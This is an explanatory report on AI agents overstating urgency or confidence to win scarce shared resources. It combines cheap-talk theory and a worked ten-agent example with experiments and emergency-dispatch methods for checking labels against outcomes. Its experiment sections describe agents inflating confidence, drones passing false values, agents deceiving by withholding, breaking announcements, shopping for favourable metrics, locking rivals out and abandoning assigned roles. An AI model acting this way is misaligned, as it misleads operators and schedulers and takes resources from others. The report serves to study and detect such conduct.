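# Preventing AI agents from inflating urgency claims to win shared resources

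## Why competition makes declared urgency unreliable

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as writing and testing code, searching records or comparing suppliers. People and companies now run many agents at once, and the agents share limited resources. These may include a capped number of calls to a model provider, a graphics processor (GPU), a server that runs one batch of tests at a time, or one person who must approve what the agents do. If whoever or whatever allocates these resources simply asks each agent how urgent its request is and serves the most urgent first, an agent has a reason to claim urgency whether or not the claim is true.

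People have the same reason to exaggerate urgency when they call an ambulance or order scarce supplies in wartime, and much of what is known about the problem comes from such cases. The evidence for AI agents is thinner. There appear to be no field studies of deployed agents exaggerating urgency, so the argument relies on laboratory experiments with language models and on economic theory developed for humans.

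The shortages are real. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven coding agents that ran at the same time on one API key, the credential a customer uses to call a provider's model. Three of them failed because of dropped connections and a server error, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter usage). The team estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, so capacity was not the problem. HiveMind, the program they wrote in response, sorts waiting tasks by four levels from CRITICAL down to LOW, then by estimated cost, then by age. A task keeps the level it had at submission, and the sorting rule does not check whether a CRITICAL task is actually critical.

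Human attention is also scarce. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) starts with the example of one person who has two coding agents. One agent is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and one question has to wait for the other. An urgency label can matter even more when agents work across organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for such agents, recommends capping each reviewer's load and monitoring the age of the approval queue. One of its responses to overload is to pause low-priority agents, which gives an agent that can choose its own label a reason not to choose "low priority".

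### What counts as inflation

A requester's *declared priority* is the label it attaches to its own request. *True urgency* is how much is lost if the request waits, which the requester usually knows better than anyone else. The *scheduler* is the person, program or agent that decides who goes first, and the *operator* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that bears the agent's costs. *Priority inflation* means declaring a request more urgent than the requester believes it is, to get service sooner.

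A task's true urgency is how much is lost while it waits. Wang and colleagues model this as a "delay weight", the loss for each period in which the task stays unfinished. They prove that the best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking computed agent by agent is optimal. Even an honest agent can therefore report only how much would be lost by waiting, not whether it should go first. Their model doesn't address whether such reports can be trusted, because it assumes a central controller that knows every weight and has no interest of its own. In practice, the only source for the weight is often the agent that wants the answer.

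An agent can also overstate urgency by mistake. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability an agent privately assigns to its contribution being relevant from the confidence it reports to the platform, which sees only the report. A poorly calibrated agent has an inaccurate private probability, while an inflating agent reports more confidence than it privately has, and can do so even when its private probability is accurate. The paper studies confidence rather than urgency, but the same distinction applies.

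Agents can be overconfident even when they gain nothing from it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked the confidence that agents stated while they debated a question. Confidence rose by about 10.5 points in debates that ended on a wrong answer, finishing near 90%, and by about 5.5 points in debates that ended on a right one. A scheduler that sees only an "urgent" label on a request that could have waited cannot tell whether the cause is overconfidence or deliberate inflation. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues held the evidence and the agent's initial confidence fixed and changed only the reward for the report. An honest error should stay the same under that treatment, while an inflated report should change with the reward. The difference matters for the remedy, because better calibration won't stop an agent that already privately judges its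 request to be routine.

An agent's loyalty to its user is separate from its honesty about urgency. Suppose one agent works for a freelancer whose tax filing is due at five o'clock and another for a factory whose production line has stopped. If each declares "urgent" and means that its own operator will lose a great deal by waiting, both are honest, but the scheduler has trouble comparing their claims because they measure urgency on different scales. An agent inflates only when it declares more urgency than it believes there is, and this is still inflation if its operator told it to mark everything urgent. Making agents more loyal to their users does not remove the problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. If anything,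 a loyal agent has more reason to inflate, because its operator gets the time saved while strangers bear the delay.

### Ten agents and four early slots

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive to overstate urgency works. Each hour, ten agents each send one request to a shared service, which can handle four early and the other six later. Each request has a 0.2 probability of being urgent, independently of the others. Early service is worth 10 units more than waiting if the request is urgent and 2 units more if it is routine. Each agent can tell whether its own request is urgent, but the scheduler receives only the agent's label. It takes requests labelled "urgent" first and chooses at random among requests with the same label when it can't take them all early.

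If every label is honest, the four slots nearly always cover the urgent requests, since five or more turn up in only 3.3% of hours. On average 1.96 urgent requests go early, which leaves 2.04 slots for routine ones. The hourly value is

$$10 \times 1.96 + 2 \times 2.04 \approx 23.7 \text{ units.}$$

When agents label their requests honestly, serving urgent requests first is the best use of the four slots. If every agent says "urgent", the scheduler can't use the labels to tell requests apart, so it assigns the slots at random. A random request is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 units, so four slots yield 14.4, about 39% less than with honest labels. Agents with urgent requests bear the whole loss, because their chance of early service drops from 98% to 40%, while the chance for a routine request rises from 25.5% to 40%.

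Suppose one agent has a routine request and the other nine agents are honest. It has a 25.5% chance of going early if it labels the request honestly, and a 98% chance if it labels it "urgent". Early service is worth 2 units, so the 72.5-point increase gives the agent an expected gain of about 1.45 units from the false label.

This first lie does little damage to the pool. In 91% of such hours, at most three of the other nine agents have urgent requests, so they all still get slots and the liar displaces only a routine request. The lie displaces an urgent request only when four or more of the others have one. Averaged over all hours, the pool as a whole loses about 0.52 units. This small loss is probably one reason inflation is hard to stop early, since anyone monitoring total output will see almost no change.

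The damage comes as the habit spreads. In the table below an "inflating" agent labels every request urgent and an honest one labels truthfully.

| Inflating agents | Pool, units per hour | Each honest agent | Each inflating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.7 | 2.37 | – |
| 1 | 23.3 | 2.19 | 3.53 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 1.19 | 2.45 |
| 9 | 14.9 | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 14.4 | – | 1.44 |

In every row with both kinds of agent, the inflating agents do better than the honest ones, and the honest agents do worse as they become fewer. With five inflating agents, an honest agent with a routine request never gets an early slot.

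Once every agent says "urgent", none gains by going back to "routine". The other nine would fill all four early slots, so the agent would give up a 40% chance of going early, which is worth 0.8 units if its request is routine and 4 units if it is urgent. "Urgent" is the better label whatever the others do. It raises an agent's chance of an early slot from 40% to 100% if none of the other nine uses it, and from zero to 40% if all nine do. Yet every operator, looking ahead over many hours, would prefer universal honesty, at 2.37 units an hour, to universal inflation, at 1.44. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It exists only because early slots are scarce. With ten of them, every agent would go early and none would gain by faking urgency.

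### Why a free label stops carrying information

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it has no direct effect on what anyone, including the sender, gains or loses. Farrell and Rabin (1996) caution in *Cheap Talk* that such messages are not necessarily worthless. People act on them, and a listener whom the speaker misleads may do something that is bad for the speaker too.

"Cheap Talk" (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to show when talk can be believed. A company, Rayco, has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and only the applicant, Sally, knows how able she is. In one version, Sally would be bored in the easy job if she is able and miserable in the demanding one if she is not. She tells the truth, and Rayco can believe her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. In another version, the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor performance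 closely, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then say the same thing whether or not she is able, so Rayco learns nothing from it.

In an urgency queue, agents with routine requests and agents with urgent ones both benefit from being served earlier. If some label improved an agent's chances even slightly, every agent would use it, and the scheduler would then have no reason to favour it. Once agents' choices settle, all the labels in use must therefore give the same chance of early service, so they carry no information the scheduler can use. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, describes a standard case in which communication fails entirely because the sender always wants the receiver to say yes.

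In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. The sender wants the receiver to believe something a little higher than the truth, though not as high as possible. They proved that in equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. These reports become less precise as the two parties' interests move apart.

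Suppose true urgency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each requester does best when the scheduler acts as though its urgency were 0.12 higher than it is. In the simplest version of the model, at most two urgency levels can then be informative, with "low" covering everything below 0.26 and "high" everything above. The scheduler acts on the average of the range reported, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A requester exactly at the border wants the scheduler to act on 0.38, so it is equally well served by either report. Requesters below the border prefer "low" because "high" would move the scheduler further from the response they want. A four-level scale such as HiveMind's can stay informative only if requesters want to exaggerate by less than one twenty-fourth of the scale. Once they want to exaggerate by a quarter of the scale, no wording conveys anything about urgency. This suggests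 that adding finer grades to an urgency form will not help if requesters already exaggerate on the coarse ones.

All of this assumes a sender who lies whenever it benefits from lying. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, and language models may too. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) ran the Sobel and Crawford game on eight models in nearly 40,000 calls. The models reported the true value plus their own bias instead of giving vague ranges. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true value, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing.

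If agents report urgency as a number, the scheduler can subtract the inflation, provided it knows the bias and the bias stays steady. This correction doesn't work when agents choose a label instead, because a routine request marked "urgent" looks exactly like one that really is urgent.

Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, offer another reason not to assume the worst. In their simulated trading firm, a manager agent divided a fixed pot of capital between two traders based on their reports, and the traders misreported in 4 of 1,200 decisions. The firm ran on a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the design did not establish that a false report would have benefited a trader. Zhou and colleagues made the payoff from selection explicit, and in their experiments agents did inflate their reports. The theory is best read as describing where a queue ends up if its members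 respond to incentives, and how quickly present-day agents move in that direction is an empirical question.

### What restores the information

Cheap talk fails because the message is free, cannot be checked and comes from someone with a competing interest. Changing any of these helps. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places free talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a sender may stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. Between them, lying is possible but has a cost. A cost can separate urgent requests from routine ones because the "urgent" label is worth more to agents whose requests are urgent. In the ten-agent example, if the other agents are honest, the label is worth 1.45 units to an agent with a routine request and about 7.25 to one with an urgent request. A cost between those figures deters only agents with routine requests. If the cost is a penalty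 for lying, its size has to reflect how often anyone checks the claims.

Evidence works by limiting who can send the message. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk, where the messages available to a sender do not depend on the truth, with hard information, where they do. Any agent can type "urgent", but without forgery it cannot produce a failing health check from a server that is running normally.

Some claims are also credible without the speaker giving anything up or offering proof. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing from praise for both goods, since the seller gains from any sale, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In his example, that comparison alone raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. An agent with two requests and one early slot is in much the same position.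 Its claim to outrank other agents deserves suspicion, but it has no motive to misstate which of its own requests matters more.

Repetition can help, because agents that share a queue every hour can respond to one another. When every agent inflates, each gets 0.93 units an hour less than when all are honest. A lie that gained an agent 1.45 units once but led all the others to inflate would leave that agent worse off within two hours. But this deterrent works only if somebody notices the lie, and a single "urgent" label doesn't prove a lie when a fifth of all requests are urgent. The agent must also expect to use the queue again, and a program that a user starts for one task and then shuts down has no reputation to protect.

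Repeated dealings between agents can even make things worse for whoever is left out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, put three profit-seeking agents, A, B and C, in a simulated queue for one GPU, with 30 hours of work to do and only 20 cheap hours available. An agent that had finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue, but then went to the back itself. A used this power after its first stage in four of six trials, always for C. C returned the favour in four of the six, and one log includes the line "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When the move was free, A and C tended to share the cheap hours and B failed to complete its job.

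This result, though, bears more on queue-jumping than on inflation, because no agent in that queue made a false claim of urgency. The alliance was unfair to B, but it finished more jobs than plain turn-taking would have. Under the rules of the game, turn-taking would have spent 18 of the cheap hours on three first stages and left no agent able to afford its second stage.

### One operator or many

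Shared goals are the most direct way to make urgency claims informative again, so it matters a great deal who owns the agents. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, where they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. If all ten agents in the example work for one operator and aim to maximize its total, they have no reason to inflate urgency. The operator's other agents would lose the 1.45 units that the inflating agent gains, plus another 0.52 that no agent gains. The agents could still make honest mistakes or mean different things by "urgent". The operator can also ignore the labels and set the weights itself, as the controller does in Wang and colleagues' model.

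However, agents with the same owner can still have competing aims. If an operator tells each agent to finish its own task as fast as possible, and judges it only on that, the agents will compete with one another. Something similar happened on Google's own data-centre network, where applications drifted towards the highest priority class. The operator can partly fix this problem by rewriting the agents' instructions.

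With many operators, nobody is in that position. One company's agent collects the 1.45 units, other companies lose about 1.97 between them, and the agent has done nothing its own operator would object to. An operator can forbid its agent to inflate, but that agent then gets less than the others if they keep inflating. An honest agent among nine inflating ones averages 0.80 units an hour, while the others average 1.57.

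## What AI agents do when their own reports decide who is served

The closest experimental evidence concerns confidence, not urgency. Zhou and colleagues gave six agents a web-search task in which each agent proposed documents and stated how likely they were to be relevant. The platform used the proposals of the two agents that reported the highest confidence. Two agents ran on the language model Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each version of the experiment used 200 search queries and produced 1,200 reports.

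The team held each agent's proposal, evidence and first stated confidence fixed. The same model then read one of three payoff rules and stated its confidence again. Under the neutral rule, nothing depended on the answer. Under the second, the agent gained if it was one of the two chosen, and under the third, it also earned a score for accuracy.

| Payoff rule | Average change in stated confidence, relative to neutral | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
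|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection plus accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.218 is like going from 50% to about 72% sure. Only the payoff rule changed, so it must have caused the rise. The neutral version provides a baseline, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Even with nothing at stake, the second figure differed from the first by 0.185 on average, though no agent below the cutoff moved above it.

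Only two of the six agents can be chosen, so the 95.8% that crossed the old cutoff can't all have won a place. As in the ten-agent example, when nearly every agent raises its report, the ranking becomes a much weaker guide to whose need is most urgent.

### Why the accuracy score only halved the problem

The accuracy score was a Brier score, which starts at 1 and subtracts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the proposal turns out to be relevant, 0 if it doesn't). If an agent privately believes the probability is $q$ and states $r$, it expects to score less than an honest agent by

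$$(r-q)^2.$$

On its own, this score rewards honesty, because the loss is zero only when $r=q$. But a small exaggeration lowers the expected score very little, while crossing the cutoff gains the agent the full value of a place. In this experiment, a place was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1. An agent that believed 0.50 but needed to state 0.60 to be chosen would lose 0.01 in expected score and gain 1, and practically any exaggeration that won a place left the agent better off. Zhou and colleagues prove that raising the weight doesn't fully solve this, since an agent close enough to the cutoff still gains by exaggerating.

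An agent that cared only about its payoff would therefore have exaggerated whenever that won it a place, yet almost half of the agents below the cutoff stayed there. They may have been reluctant to exaggerate, or they may not have worked out that it would raise their payoff. A second test suggests that poor calculation was at least part of the reason. The team gave agents a table with the expected payoff of every report they could make, without marking the best one, and 75.3% of those below the cutoff crossed it under the same rule. These agents also saw their rivals' reports, so the table may not explain the whole increase. Still, if some of the restraint comes from poor calculation, it may not last as models improve.

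To estimate the damage that inflation can do, the team also had a program choose each agent's report to maximise that agent's expected payoff. On the search task, the quality of the final ranking fell from 0.453 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with honest reports to 0.274 when agents were rewarded only for being selected. In another task, which is closer to an urgency queue, six specialist agents each investigated a possible cause of a database fault and competed for two places on the escalation list. Honest reports met the benchmark's test of success in 90.7% of cases, compared with 50% for payoff-maximising reports. These figures estimate the effect of fully strategic reporting, and the unaided models were less strategic.

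Improving the agents' private judgement didn't help much either. Letting them discuss their estimates cut the average squared error of their beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198. But when the program based its reports on those better beliefs, with selection and accuracy both rewarded, it reproduced the honest allocation on only 2.5% of queries.

### How confidence differs from urgency

For a scheduler, an agent's confidence in its own contribution resembles urgency. Only the agent knows its private estimate, and reporting a higher one improves its chance of getting a scarce place that another agent then loses. But a claim about relevance can be checked later, because someone can read the document and decide whether it was relevant, even if the platform didn't choose it. An urgency claim is about what would have been lost if the request had waited, and nobody observes that once the request has gone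 first. If a coding agent calls its test run urgent, goes first, and the release ships on time, the release might have shipped on time anyway.

The scales also differ. A probability means the same thing for every agent and can't exceed 1, while urgency has no natural maximum and depends on whose losses an agent counts. Both differences probably make urgency easier to inflate than confidence. But the prompts in this experiment stated the reward for being chosen, and an agent in a real queue may never see its incentives stated so plainly. So the direction of the result is probably a better guide to urgency than the figure of 0.218.

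The baseline may also be unreliable, because the experiment defines an agent's "private belief" as the confidence it stated before learning the payoff rule. An agent that habitually overstates its confidence would already have done so by then, and the experiment would count the overstatement as honest.

### A relay that misreported values

Huang and colleagues tested an agent that reports facts about the world instead of its own confidence. Two simulated drones explore a grid in which each cell is worth between −1 (a hazard) and 2. Each round, a coordinator names four target cells, and only the first drone learns what they are worth. It passes the targets and their values to the second drone, which picks a cell using that information alone. The first drone then picks from the remaining cells. Both drones have instructions to put the team's score ahead of their own.

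Over eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone passed on 128 values, of which 72 (56%) were false. The share ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. In one opening round, the first drone reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the overrated cell, which left the best one for the first drone. Together they scored 3 points, the same total they would have reached if the first drone had been honest and the second had taken the best cell, so the lie only moved a point from the second drone to the first.

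That kind of lie is compatible with the drones' instructions, because the team loses nothing. In a queue, a false claim can do more harm, since a routine request may displace an urgent one. But an agent rarely sees what the other agents are waiting for, so it could easily conclude that going first harms nobody. In the ten-agent example, that would usually be nearly true for the first agent that lies, but false once several do.

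The 56% probably overstates how much of the misreporting was strategic. All eight runs used the same incentives, so there is no comparison with a drone that has no score of its own to protect. Some of the false reports look like mistakes. For example, in the last round of the same run, the first drone reported a hazard as worth 1, and neither drone went there. The pattern of errors is better evidence of strategy than the 56%, because the most common errors swapped values of 1 and 2, as a drone would do to steer its partner away from the best cell.

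### Deception without a stated payoff

In both experiments the prompt stated what an agent stood to gain, so a model might have exaggerated because it thought it was playing a game it was supposed to win. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that cue in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Their GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could talk freely. The agents' goals were written as a story that did not mention strategy or deception.

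The agents still deceived one another. When their goals competed, 21.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 28.65% when their goals were fully aligned. Invented claims became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. This is consistent with scarcity encouraging false claims, although the agents had also had more time to learn by the late rounds.

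The result for aligned agents seems to conflict with the theory of cheap talk, which holds that agents with a common goal have no reason to mislead one another. The two groups did seem to deceive in different ways. Among the rounds that the team classed as either planned or impulsive, about 19% were planned when goals were aligned, compared with 80% when they competed. The aligned agents' false statements may therefore be closer to careless talk, such as announcing one thing and then doing another, than to exploitation. They are still a problem for a scheduler that relies on them. An operator who owns every agent in a queue removes much of the motive to inflate urgency, but can't assume that the labels will be accurate.

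The study also found that agents can deceive without making a false statement. In 61% to 93% of the planned rounds, the agent sent no deceptive message and carried out its plan by withholding something. An agent in a queue could do the same. It might mark a request urgent at nine o'clock, learn at ten that the deadline has moved to next week, and leave the label unchanged. Or it might never mention that it could use yesterday's results instead. A check that looks only for false statements would miss both cases, because each statement was true when the agent made it.

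An agent can also gain an advantage by proposing criteria that favour it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of a model that each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents lost the contest and gave up their tasks. Agents that can suggest what counts as urgent would have the same opportunity to favour their own requests.

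### Promises that agents had not made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how readily models depart from their public statements. Each model read the rules of a game and every player's announced move, including its own, then chose its actual move in private. In one of the six games, fishermen share a lake and each may catch up to five fish. They keep their catch if the total is at most three fish per fisherman; otherwise they get nothing.

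Across nine models and groups of three to five players, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. This figure overstates the problem for a queue because it includes broken announcements that hurt nobody. In another game, the group needs one volunteer, so if two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out harmlessly. The models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm the group, as it would for an agent that calls a routine request urgent.

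Even the 38.4% figure needs cautious interpretation, because the experimenters wrote the announcements and the models were therefore breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Each prompt also said that the goal was to maximise the final payout, so a model that ignored its announcement was arguably just following instructions. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, avoids the first problem by having agents form a private plan, make their own announcement and then act, over ten rounds. The experimenters can then check whether an agent already planned to break its announcement when it made it.

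For urgency claims, the promise study's more interesting finding may be that the agents' reasoning often did little to acknowledge a broken announcement. Another model, GPT-5.1, read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and rated how far it acknowledged the break. For most of the models tested, the majority of the ratings were low, and some of the reasoning didn't mention the announcement at all.

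This complicates the definition of priority inflation, which compares what an agent declares with what it believes. An agent might choose "urgent" because urgent requests go first, without ever estimating how long its task could wait. There would then be no estimate to compare with the label, and nothing in the agent's reasoning would look like a decision to lie.

### Rules that reward honesty

Agents can also be more truthful than people. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets in which five agents compete for five places, such as jobs or schools. Each agent has a true ranking of the places but may submit a false one to the central rule that assigns them.

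One such rule is deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to the first place on its list. Each place holds the best applicant it has seen so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next place on their lists. Because a place drops the applicant it is holding if a better one applies later, an applicant loses nothing by trying for its favourite first, and no false list can get it a better place.

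Under this rule, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted their true rankings substantially more often than people did in a comparable experiment, where the rate was 45% to 55%. The agents were told how the procedure worked but not that honesty was the best strategy. In every setting, the rule produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials, meaning that no applicant and place would both have preferred each other to the match they got. When agents instead negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, they reached a stable result in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those with random partners, and in a few settings they nearly always reached a stable result without any central rule.

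This is encouraging for incentive-compatible rules, under which a requester does best by reporting truthfully, but the agents' honesty didn't follow the incentives closely. Top trading cycles is another rule under which a false list can't help. It lets applicants swap the places where they have priority, and if everyone is honest, the result is always efficient, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In some settings, more than half of the trials were inefficient, so at least one agent in each of those trials must have submitted a false list that couldn't have helped it. Those settings all described a job market, although the rule was the same in the versions about schools and nurseries. The wording of a prompt may affect honesty as much as the rule does. Top trading cycles also didn't always produce more honesty than a modified form of deferred acceptance in which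 lying can sometimes help.

This task was easier to do honestly than declaring urgency would be. Each agent only had to repeat the true ranking given in its prompt, so a model that tends to copy its instructions faithfully would look honest. Ranking its own options is also closer to comparing two of its own requests, which an agent has little reason to do dishonestly. The agent isn't claiming that it needs a place more than anyone else does.

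### Overload without false claims

A queue can also break down when no agent says anything false. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for service 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents that flood a queue gain an advantage by repeating their requests instead of exaggerating them. Each request may be for a job the agent is really trying to run, so checking urgency labels would not stop the flooding. Anthropic gives figures for a single run and doesn't name the model, so there is no way to tell how common this is.

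Huang and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which agents ask for too much computing power. Five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 units per round, and each can ask for between 2 and 8. If the total of all the requests, $R$, is more than 20, each agent receives

$$\text{amount requested} \times \left(\frac{20}{R}\right)^2.$$

If all five agents ask for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. Asking for 8 gets an agent the most computing power whatever the others do. But when all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, so half of the server's 20 units sit idle even though no agent has lied.

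The team tried three prompts. One told agents to put the quality of their own work first, another to put avoiding overload first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Agents wasted less capacity when the prompt didn't put their own work first, but they overloaded the server under all three. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back, even though every agent received a report each round on how much capacity they were losing. Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that warnings and appeals to fairness are often not enough when nothing in the rules enforces them.

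This kind of overload can look a lot like priority inflation, because in both cases demand seems to exceed what the work needs, but it requires a different remedy. If agents flood a queue with sincere requests, limits on how often or how much each one can ask will help, while stricter checks on urgency only add delay. The failures in the HiveMind example were of this kind, since they came from agents starting all at once, not from urgency claims.

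### How much depends on the model and the setting

Results from one model don't reliably predict how another will behave. In the promise games, Qwen3-30B broke its announcements in 29.4% of scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash in 68.2%. Huang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in a simulated warehouse, where a packing agent lost points whenever it had nothing to pack. The agent took over the picking agent's work in nine of ten runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on GPT-4o mini it kept to its assigned role in all ten, even as its score kept falling. They suggest that stronger models may be more willing to abandon a role when doing so is rewarded, though a comparison of two models, both now old, can't establish that.

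Anthropic's runs of the conflict over the server program suggest that newer models may also be better at settling conflicts. With the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. However, Anthropic notes that its strongest models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

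The same model can also behave very differently from one setting to another. Llama-3.3-70B broke 58.9% of its announcements in the promise games but almost never misreported in the trading firm that Zhang, Febbo and Saini simulated. In the promise games, the model had instructions to maximise its payout and could easily calculate the gain from breaking an announcement. In the trading firm, it wasn't clear that a false report would have gained it anything. An operator who wants to know whether agents will inflate urgency therefore needs to test the model it uses, with the instructions and incentives the agents will have.

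Agents that share a model tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their branch (a separate line of work on the code). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and often different models, but still less than people do.

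This could change how inflation spreads. In the ten-agent example, the damage grows as one agent after another starts to inflate its claims. If all ten agents run on one model with similar instructions, they could all start claiming "urgent" in the same hour, and the full loss to the pool would come at once.

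## Measuring whether urgency labels still carry information

To notice when agents start inflating urgency, an operator has to compare their labels with what actually happened. The best-tested example is emergency dispatch, where a dispatcher gives each call a priority over the telephone, an ambulance crew later examines the patient, and researchers compare the priority with the crew's findings. These studies concern people, not AI agents, and the dispatcher chooses the label, not the caller, but the arithmetic is the same for any queue that uses labels.

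### What to record

For each request, the log should record the label, the facts the agent had when it chose the label, the queue length at that moment, the wait and the outcome. The facts have to go into the log at once, because a label can be right when an agent chooses it and look wrong an hour later. Scott and Clawson (2026), in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, give the example of a patient who is not alert during the emergency call but is fully alert when the crew arrives. The dispatcher's finding described the patient at the time of the call, so the crew's later finding doesn't make it a mistake.

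Comparing wait times across priority levels shows how much an agent gains from a top label. In *Priority accuracy by dispatch centers and Emergency Medical Services professionals*, which covers 114,459 injured patients, ambulances took a median of 7.5 minutes at the highest priority and 11.0 minutes at the next. But when McInnis and colleagues (2025) studied prolonged seizures, they found that median response times for high- and low-priority calls were within two minutes of each other, and that over 90% of both groups got a crew with advanced training. Agents have little reason to inflate a label that hardly changes the service they receive.

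The outcome is the hardest part to measure because the operator never observes the loss avoided by going first. The operator has to choose a substitute, and should do so before seeing any results. In *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions*, Levy, Crowe and colleagues (2024) had eight ambulance systems vote on which treatments and diagnoses were time-critical, meaning roughly that the patient needed help within minutes. Items with at least 75% of the votes went on the list, and items with less than 25% stayed off. The rest went to a second round, where half the votes were enough. An operator of coding agents could draw up a similar list, with entries such as "a live service was down" or "a release was due within the hour". Whoever judges the outcomes shouldn't see the labels, since the word "urgent" may sway them.

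### How many requests claim the top class

The share of requests in the top class is the simplest measure to track, and it rises early. In the ten-agent example, one inflating agent barely changes the pool's output but raises the share of requests marked "urgent" from 20% to 28%. Five inflating agents raise it to 60%. Counting each agent's requests separately detects inflation even sooner. In the same example, the probability that an honest agent marks five given requests in a row "urgent" is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. An agent that does so is worth checking, though its job may be mostly emergencies.

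The share can also change because the rules do. *Implementation of a new emergency medical communication centre organization in Finland* compares 67,610 calls to a reorganised dispatch centre and the older municipal ones. The new centre gave more calls the highest of four priorities and fewer calls the third. In Quebec, an expert committee revised the priorities of 126 call codes in June 2023, raising 102 and lowering 24. Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, found that the revision affected 16% of the 2023 calls they studied. An operator that doesn't record rule changes could easily mistake their effects for inflation.

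### From counts to rates

To learn whether the labels are right, the operator has to compare them with outcomes. Binks, Wallis and Stassen (2025), in *The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation*, did this for 242,576 emergency responses in South Africa's Western Cape province. They compared the dispatchers' two priority levels with the colour grades that crews gave patients, counting red and orange as urgent.

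| | Crew found urgent | Crew found not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | 29,262 | 48,324 | 77,586 |
| Priority 2 | 25,219 | 139,771 | 164,990 |
| Total | 54,481 | 188,095 | 242,576 |

*Over-triage* means giving a case a higher priority than it turns out to need, and *under-triage* means giving it a lower one. The table has 48,324 over-triaged cases and 25,219 under-triaged ones, but the rates depend on the denominator. The over-triaged cases are 62.3% of priority 1 calls and 25.7% of non-urgent patients. The under-triaged cases are 15.3% of priority 2 calls and 46.3% of urgent patients. Some researchers divide by all calls instead. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* does this for 22,345 Swedish calls and reports 26.4% over-triage and 22.9% under-triage. The same method would give the Western Cape rates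 of 19.9% and 10.4%.

To judge how far to trust a top label, a scheduler should measure over-triage as a share of top labels, which is 62.3% here. To estimate how many urgent requests the labels miss, it should measure under-triage as a share of urgent cases, which is 46.3%. The 15.3% figure looks much better partly because most patients aren't urgent.

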